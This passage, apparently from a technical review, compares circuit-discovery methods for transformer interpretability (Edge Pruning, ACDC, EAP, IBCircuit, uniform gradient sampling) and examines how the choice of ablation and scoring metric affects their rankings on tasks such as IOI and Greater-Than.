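The warning seems to conflict with the usual argument that a search with KL divergence has a reason to keep negative heads. One possible explanation is that EAP-IG-KL only estimates the effect of removing a head, using gradients at blended prompts, where the head's influence may differ from its influence on the clean prompt. The OR gate suggests a more favourable explanation, in which EAP-IG-KL finds redundant components that activation patching misses because either one can compensate for the loss of the other. The faithfulness scores fit both explanations. To tell them apart,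 one would have to look at which edges the circuit contains, or ablate further parts of the circuit and the full model and check that they still behave alike. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of ablation test on the IOI circuit, but it takes a lot of compute, and there is no obvious rule for choosing what to ablate.

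## Edge Pruning judged by KL divergence and by logit difference

Edge Pruning tries to find a set of edges that works well together by training a mask for every edge at once, with KL divergence as the loss. ACDC and EAP don't search for such a set. ACDC tests edges one at a time, and EAP scores each edge as if the rest of the model stayed intact. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 small, and Edge Pruning came first on the harder tasks by both KL divergence and the task metrics. However, Edge Pruning was trained on KL divergence, one of the scores, and the comparison left out subnetwork probing, the older method it most resembles.

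### A trainable mask on every edge

Edge Pruning uses resample ablation but lets an edge be partly in the circuit. Each edge has a mask between 0 and 1, and a mask of 0.3 passes on 30% of the earlier node's current output and 70% of its corrupted output. The model's output changes smoothly with the masks, so gradient descent can train all of them together while the model's weights stay fixed. This takes extra memory because each node reads its own mixture instead of a shared running total, so the program must store every earlier output separately.

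During training, each mask is drawn at random from a hard concrete distribution, the stretched and clipped distribution that subnetwork probing also uses. Training adjusts one parameter per mask, $\ln\alpha$, and a higher value pushes the mask towards 1. When $\ln\alpha$ is 0, the mask is exactly 0 on about 3% of draws and exactly 1 on another 3%. When $\ln\alpha$ is −4, the mask is exactly 0 on about 92% of draws.

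The loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty for missing a target sparsity. With $s$ for the current sparsity and $t$ for the target, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1\,(t-s) + \lambda_2\,(t-s)^2$$

Training adjusts the masks to lower the loss but adjusts the multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it. While the circuit has too many edges, both multipliers grow, which increases the pressure to remove edges. The target rises from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs tended to end slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set it above 1, a value no circuit can reach.

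High sparsity was also hard to reach with edge masks alone, so Edge Pruning adds a mask for each node. An edge is kept only if its own mask and its source node's mask are both on, so switching off one node removes all its outgoing edges.

Some masks are still fractions at the end of training, so Edge Pruning rounds them to 0 or 1. If the average mask is 0.03, for example, it sets the largest 3% of masks to 1 and the rest to 0. The cutoff usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Because of this rounding, the finished circuit differs slightly from the one that training optimised.

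Like Edge Pruning, subnetwork probing as adapted by Conmy and colleagues blends clean and corrupted activations and can use KL divergence as its loss. But it masks a component's whole output, so it can't keep a head's edge to one later component and drop its edge to another. It also adds a fixed penalty for each active mask instead of aiming for a given sparsity, so researchers learn the circuit's size only after training. The version that Gupta and colleagues tested on InterpBench masks individual edges, so it closely resembles Edge Pruning. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) masks nodes again, but at several levels, from whole components down to neurons.

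### Four tasks on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues tested two versions of IOI, one with a single sentence template, as in Conmy and colleagues' experiments, and one with 30 templates. The other tasks were Greater-Than and Gendered Pronoun, in which the model completes sentences like "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". The main searches used 50 to 200 examples, and the scores come from separate test examples (36,084 for the 30-template IOI). This separation matters most for Edge Pruning, which trains tens of thousands of masks and might score well on its training prompts by fitting their quirks.

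All scores use resample ablation. On Greater-Than, both metrics cover only the hundred two-digit year endings, so KL divergence can't penalise a circuit for predicting something other than a year.

| Task | Edge Pruning by KL divergence | Edge Pruning by task metric |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, one template | Competitive at low sparsity, slightly ahead at high sparsity | First |
| Gendered Pronoun | Competitive at low sparsity, slightly ahead at high sparsity | First |
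| IOI, 30 templates | Clearly first | First |
| Greater-Than | Clearly first | First |

The harder tasks are the 30-template IOI and Greater-Than. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that ACDC's one-by-one tests and EAP's linear estimates work well enough when a task has one template or only two likely answers.

For the 30-template IOI, they also report exact figures at a sparsity of 96.6%, or about 1,100 edges:

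| Algorithm | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | not run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.66 | 43 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | **0.25** | 46 minutes | **0.22** | 49 minutes | **0.20** | 51 minutes |

If the full model gave the right name a probability of 100%, a KL divergence of 0.25 would mean that the circuit gives it 78%. ACDC's 0.92 would mean 40%, and EAP's 3.47 would mean 3%. A circuit that split its probability evenly between the two names would have a KL divergence of 0.69, which is better than ACDC's. The full model actually gives the right name less than 100%, so these conversions are rough. Twelve runs of Edge Pruning with different random seeds gave similar KL divergences, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

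Edge Pruning also matched ACDC on both KL divergence and logit difference with fewer edges. Its circuit at 98.8% sparsity, with about 390 edges, performed as well as ACDC's at 96.8% sparsity, with about 1,040. Bhaskar and colleagues report this as 2.65 times fewer edges.

Edge Pruning always takes 3,000 steps with 32 prompts each, so it processes 96,000 prompts whatever the size of the dataset. With 200 examples, it uses each one 480 times. *PAHQ* (2025), a paper on speeding up circuit discovery, objects that Edge Pruning's nearly constant running time reflects this fixed budget, not how long it would take to converge on a larger dataset. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning and EAP each process the data about once, so comparing their speed is fairer. But EAP's circuit from 200 examples took 21 seconds to find and had a lower KL divergence than its circuit from 100,000 examples, which took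 3.4 hours.

### How the gap depends on the metric

On the 30-template IOI, EAP does far worse than Edge Pruning by KL divergence, which is 14 times higher for EAP in Bhaskar and colleagues' table. Other measurements suggest a much smaller gap by logit difference. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) ran both algorithms on IOI at about 94% sparsity. EAP's circuit had a logit difference of 3.13, which is 90% of Edge Pruning's 3.48.

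Gu and colleagues report no KL divergence for EAP, and their circuits have almost twice as many edges, so the two experiments are not exactly comparable. Still, one would expect this contrast if EAP searched with logit difference, which is unaffected by edges that raise the logits of all names equally.

Switching the metric can swap the order of two algorithms that score almost the same. Gu and colleagues' hybrid method uses EAP with a lenient threshold to discard unpromising edges, then runs Edge Pruning on the rest. It scored slightly better than plain Edge Pruning on KL divergence (0.188 against 0.190) and slightly worse on logit difference (3.42 against 3.48). Gu and colleagues describe the hybrid as slightly less faithful on both metrics, which contradicts their KL figures. The difference in running time is clearer, with the hybrid taking 46% less time.

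At high sparsity, EAP alone dropped some of the IOI circuit's four S-Inhibition heads, which stop later heads from copying the repeated name. The hybrid kept all four. Gu and colleagues argue that these heads matter through their cooperation with other heads, so each one scores low by itself.

A circuit can also have a positive average logit difference but often give the wrong answer. One of Bhaskar and colleagues' sparsest circuits for the Gendered Pronoun task has about 70 edges and an average logit difference of 0.97. On a single prompt, that difference would make the right pronoun 2.6 times as probable as the wrong one, but the circuit's accuracy is only 55%. Large positive differences on some prompts could produce that average even if the circuit fails on many others.

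Greater-Than has a different loophole, since a circuit that always predicts 99 would get a nearly perfect probability difference. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a version of the metric that compares only the ten years after the start year with the ten years before it. Edge Pruning also ranked first on this version.

Second place varies between ACDC and EAP. ACDC has a much lower KL divergence than EAP on the 30-template IOI, but EAP does better than ACDC on Greater-Than at high sparsity and still performs reasonably well at 99.5%, with about 160 edges. The two comparisons differ in task, sparsity and score, so they don't show which of these differences puts EAP ahead.

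Edge Pruning's advantage mostly disappears when the score measures resemblance to hand-made circuits. Its AUC is slightly higher than ACDC's on IOI and slightly lower on Greater-Than, although it is clearly ahead on KL divergence for both tasks. These AUCs compare nodes, not edges, and the IOI score ignores MLPs, so they don't measure whether an algorithm chose better connections between the right heads. Bhaskar and colleagues, like Hanna and colleagues, trust faithfulness more than overlap with hand-made circuits.

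### What ACDC and EAP were searching for

Bhaskar and colleagues state that Edge Pruning minimises KL divergence, but they don't name the search objective for ACDC or EAP in the paper or in the documentation for their code, Princeton NLP's *Edge Pruning For Circuit Discovery*. According to the documentation, they ran the original ACDC and EAP code with thin wrappers around it.

EAP almost certainly didn't search with KL divergence, because that would give every edge a score of zero. If it used the task metrics, as Syed and colleagues did, then the KL scores evaluate EAP on a metric it didn't use to choose edges. ACDC can search with either. Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence, and if Bhaskar and colleagues followed them, the KL comparison between ACDC and Edge Pruning was fair.

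Scoring by the task metric removes this advantage, because Edge Pruning never trains on logit difference or probability difference. It still came first on all four tasks, even though EAP probably used those metrics in its search. Edge Pruning's lead over EAP therefore can't come only from training on the scoring metric.

The advantage does exist, though. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran Edge Pruning with its usual KL loss and with a cross-entropy loss specific to the task, and scored both sets of circuits by task accuracy:

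| Task | Training loss | Average number of edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 499 | 96.95% |
| IOI | Cross-entropy | 320 | **98.65%** |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 3,428 | 88.25% |
| Docstring | Cross-entropy | 1,749 | **99.75%** |

Each pair of rows uses the same algorithm, but changing the loss cut the number of edges by a factor of 1.6 on IOI and 2.0 on Docstring, and accuracy still rose. These reductions are not much smaller than the 2.65-fold reduction that Bhaskar and colleagues report for Edge Pruning over ACDC, so differences in search objective could produce a gap of roughly that size between two algorithms.

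Chen and colleagues suggest that the KL loss keeps edges that preserve the rest of the output distribution but aren't needed for the task. They also found that circuits from different random seeds had less in common when trained with cross-entropy. They don't report KL divergences for these circuits, so we don't know how far their predictions over the rest of the vocabulary diverge from the full model's. The divergence could be large, since IOI accuracy here only requires the right name to be more probable than the wrong one.

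### All three algorithms searching with KL divergence

A fairer test gives every algorithm the same objective. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning on IOI with KL divergence and then scored the circuits by normalised logit difference, where 1 means a perfect match with the full model. They also measured how often each circuit reproduced the model's wrong answers:

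| Algorithm | Edges | Faithfulness, resample | Faithfulness, mean | Errors reproduced, resample | Errors reproduced, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 402 | 0.887 | 1.167 | 24.8% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 | 0.905 | 0.987 | 51.4% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 | 1.002 | 1.486 | 17.6% | 11.4% |

With resample ablation, Edge Pruning matches the model's average logit difference almost exactly and has the fewest edges. Its lead on logit difference therefore doesn't depend on the other algorithms using a different search objective. The circuit sizes aren't equally informative for all three algorithms. For EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest tested circuit with a validation score of at least 0.85. EAP-IG's circuit has 6,498 edges, a fifth of the graph. That looks like one of a few preset sizes, so a somewhat smaller circuit might also have passed.

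With mean ablation, Edge Pruning's circuit overshoots the full model's logit difference by 49%. It still ranks first if a higher score is better, but it drops from first to last, behind EAP-IG and ACDC, if the aim is to match the model. The circuits are the same in both columns, so the change comes entirely from what replaces the missing edges. Edge Pruning trained its masks with activations from corrupted prompts, and apparently the masks don't carry over well to mean activations.

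The last two columns matter because KL divergence is supposed to favor circuits that match the model's outputs, including its mistakes. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Errors this rare have little influence on the average KL divergence, so a search can find a circuit that scores well without reproducing them. IOI has only two possible answers in this test, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right name.

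EAP-IG's circuit reproduces the most errors, but it has at least 16 times as many edges as the others, so this isn't evidence that EAP-IG is a better algorithm. In a separate experiment with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half the total weight in the KL objective. The circuits then reproduced 37.0% of errors under mean ablation, up from 9.3%, but their agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The results of a search with KL divergence therefore also depend on which prompts the average covers.

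None of these comparisons tests Edge Pruning with zero ablation on a trained language model. Chen and colleagues found that ACDC, at the same threshold on IOI, returned much larger circuits with zero ablation than with resample ablation, averaging 2,195 edges compared with 353. The larger circuits were slightly less accurate, at 87.5% compared with 90.75%.

### Whether the masks find the model's own circuit

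Training thousands of masks to match an output might also produce a subnetwork that does the task differently from the full model. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites earlier work in which similar masks performed well on vision tasks in networks with random weights. It warns that judging circuits only by size and task performance can reward misleading explanations. Conmy and colleagues saw a related problem with subnetwork probing, whose scores improved on networks with shuffled weights.

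Bhaskar and colleagues didn't repeat the test with shuffled weights. For one circuit per task, they instead removed each of its edges from the circuit and, separately, from the full model, and measured how much the KL divergence rose in each case. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. Some edges mattered only in the circuit, but their effects were much smaller. One possible reason is that the full model has backup components that the circuit lacks.

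This is good evidence that the model uses the circuits' most important edges. It is weaker evidence about edges outside the circuits, because the check covers only edges that Edge Pruning selected.

### The missing comparison with subnetwork probing

Bhaskar and colleagues left out subnetwork probing, saying that Conmy and colleagues had found it much worse than ACDC. That was true with zero ablation and KL divergence. With resample ablation, which Edge Pruning uses, subnetwork probing was only slightly behind ACDC when both searched with KL divergence, and ahead when both searched with the task metrics.

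The omission makes Edge Pruning's results harder to explain. Its lead over ACDC could come from learning all the masks together, which subnetwork probing also does, or from masking edges instead of nodes. Running a version of subnetwork probing on the same tasks and scoring it by KL divergence would have helped separate these explanations.

In InterpBench, subnetwork probing with edge masks recovered known circuits about as well as ACDC did, and Edge Pruning does about as well as ACDC at recovering hand-made circuits. This indirectly suggests that learned edge masks may be much better at preserving the model's output than at finding the reference edges. But the models and tasks differ, and InterpBench's scores don't measure KL divergence.

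### IBCircuit: noise instead of corrupted prompts

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, did include subnetwork probing, though only for circuits made of attention heads. Their own algorithm, IBCircuit, also learns a weight for every component, but it doesn't need corrupted prompts during the search. It blends each activation $h$ with random noise $\epsilon$ that has the same mean and variance as the activations in the batch:

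$$\hat h = \lambda h + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon$$

The loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty on the information that gets past the noise. For one component, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of its activations, the penalty is

$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2-1}{2} + \frac{\lambda^2(h-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For an activation one standard deviation from the mean, the penalty is 0 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.44 at 0.5 and 2.21 at 0.9. A component therefore keeps a high weight only if adding noise to it would raise the KL divergence enough to outweigh the penalty. At the end, IBCircuit keeps the components with the highest weights.

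Bian and colleagues scored the finished circuits with resample ablation, which IBCircuit hadn't used in its search. In this respect the test was harder than the one for Edge Pruning, which used the same ablation in training and evaluation. They compared IBCircuit with subnetwork probing, ACDC and attribution patching on nodes, and with ACDC and EAP on edges, but not with Edge Pruning.

In the edge-level comparison, IBCircuit ranked first on both IOI and Greater-Than, by both KL divergence and the task metric. On Greater-Than, its probability difference stayed above 50% and its KL divergence below 0.15 even in very sparse circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 XL, its circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges, out of about 2.2 million, had a higher logit difference than EAP's.

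For node-level circuits, the ranking depended on the task and circuit size. On IOI, IBCircuit reached a higher logit difference than the other algorithms with few heads but fell behind them above 90 heads. On Greater-Than, ACDC did better than IBCircuit in small circuits, and the two were about equal above 70 heads. This held for both probability difference and KL divergence, so the choice of metric doesn't explain ACDC's lead in small circuits.

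IBCircuit's lower logit difference in large IOI circuits may not be a weakness. It was still around 4, and other papers report between 3.56 and 4.11 for the full GPT-2 small. Algorithms that scored higher may have exceeded the full model's logit difference. Bian and colleagues rank these algorithms higher because they treat a larger logit difference as better.

They also tested which parts of IBCircuit matter, using Greater-Than circuits made of attention heads. One variant replaced the noise weights with hard concrete masks, the type that subnetwork probing and Edge Pruning use. Another replaced the information penalty with subnetwork probing's penalty. The second variant did about as well as IBCircuit only in circuits with fewer than 20 heads, and did significantly worse on both metrics in larger ones.

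The result for hard concrete masks is less clear, because the paper contradicts itself about the circuit sizes at which this variant had the better probability difference. The paper's subsequent argument makes sense only if the variant led in small circuits, those with fewer than about 45 heads. At those sizes, IBCircuit and both variants had a high KL divergence from the full model. Bian and colleagues conclude that a lead in probability difference means little there, because none of the circuits still behaves much like the model. They didn't report this for ACDC or EAP, and IBCircuit's low KL divergence in sparse edge circuits suggests that the problem comes from removing whole heads, not from small circuits in general.

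## The optimal ablation study: changing the replacement value and keeping the algorithms

Like IBCircuit, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) avoids corrupted prompts, but it replaces each removed component with a trained constant instead of blending in random noise. Li and Janson ran four search algorithms with four types of ablation and scored every result by KL divergence, so their study comes close to isolating the effect of the replacement value. Their own algorithm, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), ranked first with all four ablations.

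### How an ablation can mislead a model

Li and Janson start from a question: how well could the model have done on the task without this component? An ablation that answers it should remove the component's information about the prompt and do no other damage. In practice, a replacement value can lower performance in two ways, which they call deletion and spoofing:

- Deletion: later components needed the information that the ablation removed.
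- Spoofing: the replacement value carries misleading information. It can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one. It can also conflict with the outputs of other components and produce activations unlike any in training.

The paper's example is a classifier with two possible inputs, two labels, and a single component that distinguishes the inputs. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%, which makes the KL divergence log 2, or about 0.69. If the ablation inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100% and the KL divergence is infinite.

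All the usual replacement values can cause spoofing. Zero may be a value that the component never outputs, and a value from another prompt carries information about that prompt. The mean is the best constant if the loss is squared distance and everything downstream is linear. But transformers are far from linear, so the average of two meaningful values can have a strong effect of its own.

Li and Janson also distinguish two kinds of resample ablation. Matched resample ablation, which they call counterfactual ablation, takes the replacement from a corrupted version of the same prompt, as in the comparisons so far. Random resample ablation takes the replacement from any other prompt for the same task. Their IOI prompts come from several templates, so random resampling can insert the activation for a verb at a position where the original prompt has a name.

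### The ablation loss gap and the optimal constant

The ablation loss gap is the increase in a model's loss when one ablates a component. Li and Janson compute the loss against the full model's own predictions, so with KL divergence the gap is the average divergence of the ablated model from the full one. Let $M(x)$ be the full model's output on prompt $x$, and $M_A(x,a)$ its output when the value $a$ replaces the output of component $A$. Optimal ablation uses the constant that makes the gap as small as possible:

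$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_A(x,a)\big)$$

There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Suppose a component outputs 2 on half of the prompts, where the model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%. On the other half it outputs 6, and the percentages are reversed. Suppose also that the probability of "Mary" would be 99% at an output of 0, 50% at 3 and 20% at 4. The four replacements then give:

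| Ablation | Replacement value | Probability of "Mary" | Ablation loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 99% | 1.98 |
| Random resample | 2 or 6 | 90% or 10% | 0.88 |
| Mean | 4 | 20% | 0.59 |
| Optimal | 3 | 50% | 0.37 |

None of these four replacements depends on the prompt, so they all delete the same information. Deletion contributes 0.37 to the gap here, and any remainder comes from spoofing. With zero ablation, spoofing accounts for more than four fifths of the gap.

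The optimal constant gives the smallest gap possible for a replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt. A random replacement's loss is the average of the losses from different constants, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Li and Janson note that even the optimal constant may spoof a little, because a component that always carries precise information may have no neutral value.

This guarantee doesn't cover matched resample ablation. The corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the clean one, so the replacement still carries some information about the clean prompt. Even so, matched resample ablation does more damage than optimal ablation, which Li and Janson take as evidence that most of the loss comes from spoofing.

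They measured the gap on IOI for each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small:

| Ablation | Average gap | Rank correlation with matched resample |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Random resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Matched resample | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

The average gap is about eight times larger with matched resample ablation than with optimal ablation. But for the median component, the optimal gap is 89% of the matched one, so a small number of components must account for most of the difference. The last column matters more for search algorithms. Zero ablation ranks the components' importance substantially differently from matched resampling, so an algorithm that ranks components by their individual effects would choose different components under the two ablations.

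Optimal ablation also doesn't need corrupted prompts, which are hard to write well for many tasks. For example, changing "Paris is a city in the country of" to "Paris is not a city in the country of" adds a word, which shifts every later token by one position, so the activations no longer line up with those from the original prompt.

Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as the unique answer to their question. This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' view that the ablation determines the task, because other questions can call for other ablations. Like the mean, the optimal constant can supply the information that a name comes next, so it is unsuitable for finding the part of the model that produces this information.

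### Uniform gradient sampling

UGS trains a probability for every edge. Each training step works as follows:

1. Each edge has a probability $\theta$ of belonging to the circuit, which starts at about 73%.
2. For each run of the model, UGS draws a coefficient $\alpha$ for every edge. With probability $\theta(1-\theta)$, $\alpha$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is exactly 0 or exactly 1, and a higher $\theta$ makes 1 more likely.
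3. The model runs with each edge carrying $\alpha$ times its normal value plus $1-\alpha$ times the replacement value.
4. For each edge with a fractional $\alpha$, UGS computes how fast the KL divergence changes with $\alpha$. It averages this slope over the runs in which that edge's coefficient was fractional.
5. It raises $\theta$ if including the edge lowers the divergence by more than the sparsity penalty for an extra edge, and lowers $\theta$ otherwise.

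At $\theta = 0.8$, an edge is fully in the circuit on 72% of draws, fully out on 12% and fractional on 16%. At 0.99, it is fractional on about 1% of draws. UGS therefore takes most of its measurements on edges whose inclusion is still uncertain.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average slope between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ equals the total change in loss between removing the edge and keeping it. The slope at a uniformly random $\alpha$ is therefore an unbiased estimate of that change. In the earlier example, moving an edge a fraction $t$ towards its corrupted value raises the loss by $0.1\,t^2$, and EAP's estimate is zero. The slope at a random point is $0.2\,t$, which averages 0.1, the true increase in loss from removing the edge.

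When UGS estimates an edge's effect, most other edges are either fully in the circuit or fully out of it, according to their own probabilities. UGS therefore estimates the effect of adding the edge to a plausible circuit, whereas EAP estimates the edge's effect in the intact model. The UGS estimate would be exact on average if only one edge at a time were partly in the circuit, but many are, and they can interfere with one another.

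Li and Janson considered a more direct estimate that compares the losses of sampled circuits with and without the edge. It worked poorly because the sampled circuits also differ in many other edges, and those differences obscure the edge's own effect.

Hard concrete masks also use gradients at random fractional values, but they don't draw the fractions uniformly, so an edge's average gradient can differ from its total effect even when no other edge is fractional. After 10,000 batches of training, many hard concrete parameters were still close to zero, which left their edges undecided, while all but a handful of the UGS parameters were far above or below zero. The cutoff for the final circuit therefore hardly matters for UGS.

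Both algorithms can train the optimal constants alongside the edge parameters. Training updates a component's constant only through edges whose $\alpha$ is exactly 0. Otherwise the constant would be optimized for mixing with the component's real output, but in the finished circuit it has to replace that output completely.

### Four algorithms and four ablations

Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than. They compared UGS with ACDC, EAP and hard concrete masks on edges, and scored every circuit by its KL divergence from the full model.

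| Ablation for scoring | Ablation for UGS and hard concrete search | Ablation for ACDC and EAP search | First place on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | Mean | UGS |
| Random resample | Random resample | Random resample | UGS |
| Matched resample | Matched resample | Matched resample | UGS |
| Optimal | Optimal | Matched resample | UGS |
| Zero | Not run | Not run | None |

ACDC and EAP searched for circuits with matched resample ablation, and Li and Janson then trained optimal constants for the circuits they found. Searching with optimal ablation would have taken too long, because the best constants depend on the circuit and would need to be retrained for every candidate. UGS's lead over ACDC and EAP under optimal ablation may therefore come partly from having searched with optimal ablation.

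Li and Janson report that UGS had the lowest loss at any given number of edges under every ablation they ran. They give the other three algorithms' results only as curves and don't state an order, so their reported numbers don't show whether the ranking of those three depends on the ablation.

On IOI with matched resample ablation, UGS found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges. ACDC's best circuit of a similar size to the UGS circuit had a divergence of about 0.42.

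Changing the ablation can affect the score much more than changing the algorithm. At 1,000 edges on IOI, UGS's circuits had a divergence 32% lower with optimal ablation than with matched resampling, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with random resampling. Switching from matched to random resampling therefore multiplies UGS's divergence by almost six, while ACDC's divergence at a similar size is about twice UGS's. Comparing scores from two papers that used different kinds of resampling could reverse the order of these two algorithms.

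EAP's results in this comparison are hard to interpret. Li and Janson say it ranks edges by a gradient estimate of their ablation loss gap, but plain EAP can't search with KL divergence. They don't say whether they used a different loss or took the gradient somewhere other than in the intact model, so EAP's results may reflect an unsuitable search objective.

The fairest comparison is between UGS and hard concrete masks. Both train all edges together with the same loss and sparsity penalty, and both can search with optimal ablation. So UGS's lead here can't come from the search objective or the replacement value, although tuning could still contribute.

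The main comparison omits Edge Pruning, which also uses hard concrete masks. Li and Janson tested its original code separately, on IOI with matched resampling and on Greater-Than with random resampling, and it did no better than their own version of hard concrete masks. Their version is close to subnetwork probing applied to edges, the baseline missing from Edge Pruning's own evaluation. This suggests that Edge Pruning's advantage over ACDC comes more from training masks on edges than from details specific to the method.

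### Reference circuits under optimal ablation

The choice of ablation also affects how well the hand-made circuits compare with those found by automated search. With mean, random resample and matched resample ablation, automated searches found circuits with fewer edges and 84–85% lower divergence on IOI and 70–84% lower divergence on Greater-Than. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better than the hand-made one on IOI and 42% better on Greater-Than.

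Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation. They argue that researchers built these circuits from a thorough understanding of the model, so the circuits should do well on a good measure. But the constants might also compensate for components missing from the hand-made circuits, which would narrow the gap even if those circuits were seriously incomplete.

### Whether a fitted constant flatters a circuit

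Constants trained to minimise loss could make a circuit look better than it is. If they can steer the rest of the model towards the right answers, the circuit's score partly measures how well the constants were trained. This isn't a trivial worry, since the dimensions of GPT-2 small imply about 19,000 trainable numbers in the constants.

Li and Janson answer that a constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't perform any part of a computation that depends on the prompt. They also limited the fit by giving each component a single constant, which is used on all of its removed edges and at every token position after the first. A separate constant for each edge wouldn't depend on the prompt either, but they thought it might let the model compute more.

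They tested the objection by comparing UGS's circuits with random ones. The random circuits had 400–500 edges for IOI and 200–300 for Greater-Than:

| Task | Ablation | KL, random circuits | KL, UGS circuit | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 | 21 |
| IOI | Random resample | 6.527 | 1.779 | 56 |
| IOI | Matched resample | 4.264 | 0.191 | 82 |
| IOI | Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 | 101 |
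| Greater-Than | Mean | 1.010 | 0.033 | 49 |
| Greater-Than | Random resample | 2.109 | 0.056 | 53 |
| Greater-Than | Matched resample | 1.785 | 0.021 | 65 |
| Greater-Than | Optimal | 0.900 | 0.029 | 81 |

For this test, Li and Janson trained the constants on only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000. This may be why matched resampling gives a lower divergence than optimal ablation for the UGS circuit on Greater-Than. They found that further training didn't help the random circuits much.

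The constants can't make an arbitrary set of edges perform the task. They do help bad circuits somewhat, since random circuits' divergence on IOI is 40% lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation. Optimal ablation gives the largest gap between UGS's circuits and random ones when the gap is measured in standard deviations. Matched resampling gives a larger ratio, with random circuits' divergence on IOI 22 times higher than that of UGS's circuits, compared with 15 times for optimal ablation.

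Random circuits are also an easy test. A harder one would check whether the constants make a mediocre circuit look good, or activate parts of the model that don't normally perform the task. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model wasn't using, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. However, Wang and colleagues found backup heads for IOI in GPT-2 small that take over when the main heads are ablated, so the model has some redundancy on this task.

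One could test this further by training constants for a network with shuffled weights, a check Conmy and colleagues applied to their algorithms. Scoring UGS's optimal-ablation circuits with matched resampling would also show how much of their performance depends on the constants.

### Repeating a study with means instead of zeros

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) drew conclusions about circuits from experiments with zero ablation, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation. They used six tasks, including IOI, two-digit addition and science questions, and five models with roughly two to four billion parameters.

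They built circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a backward signal designed to conserve attribution from layer to layer. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components, then built the task's circuit from those selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once for whole heads and MLPs, and once for individual MLP neurons.

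Unlike a faithfulness test, their experiments ablate the circuit and leave everything else intact. They measure two things:

- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set of the same size, as a share of the model's original accuracy.
- The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses, in percentage points, when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's circuit.

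These are the averages over all models and tasks:

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main findings held with either ablation. Circuits of heads and MLPs mattered to their tasks but were barely specific to them, while neuron circuits were much more specific. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two ablations were correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs, and for neurons at 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP.

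Li and Subramani's other main finding is that examples of the same task share most of their heads and MLPs but few of their neurons. This result depends only on which components the algorithms select, so the repetition couldn't affect it.

Some numbers did change. The necessity of RelP's neuron circuits fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 0.49 to 0.36 in its instruction-tuned version. For addition, the specificity gap of neuron circuits was larger with mean ablation in both Llama models and in Gemma-2-2B.

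The repetition tests claims about circuits and doesn't rank EAP-IG against RelP. Li and Subramani didn't match the sizes of the two methods' task circuits, and a circuit that does more damage when ablated isn't necessarily better. They also list resample and optimal ablation as alternatives but used only mean ablation.

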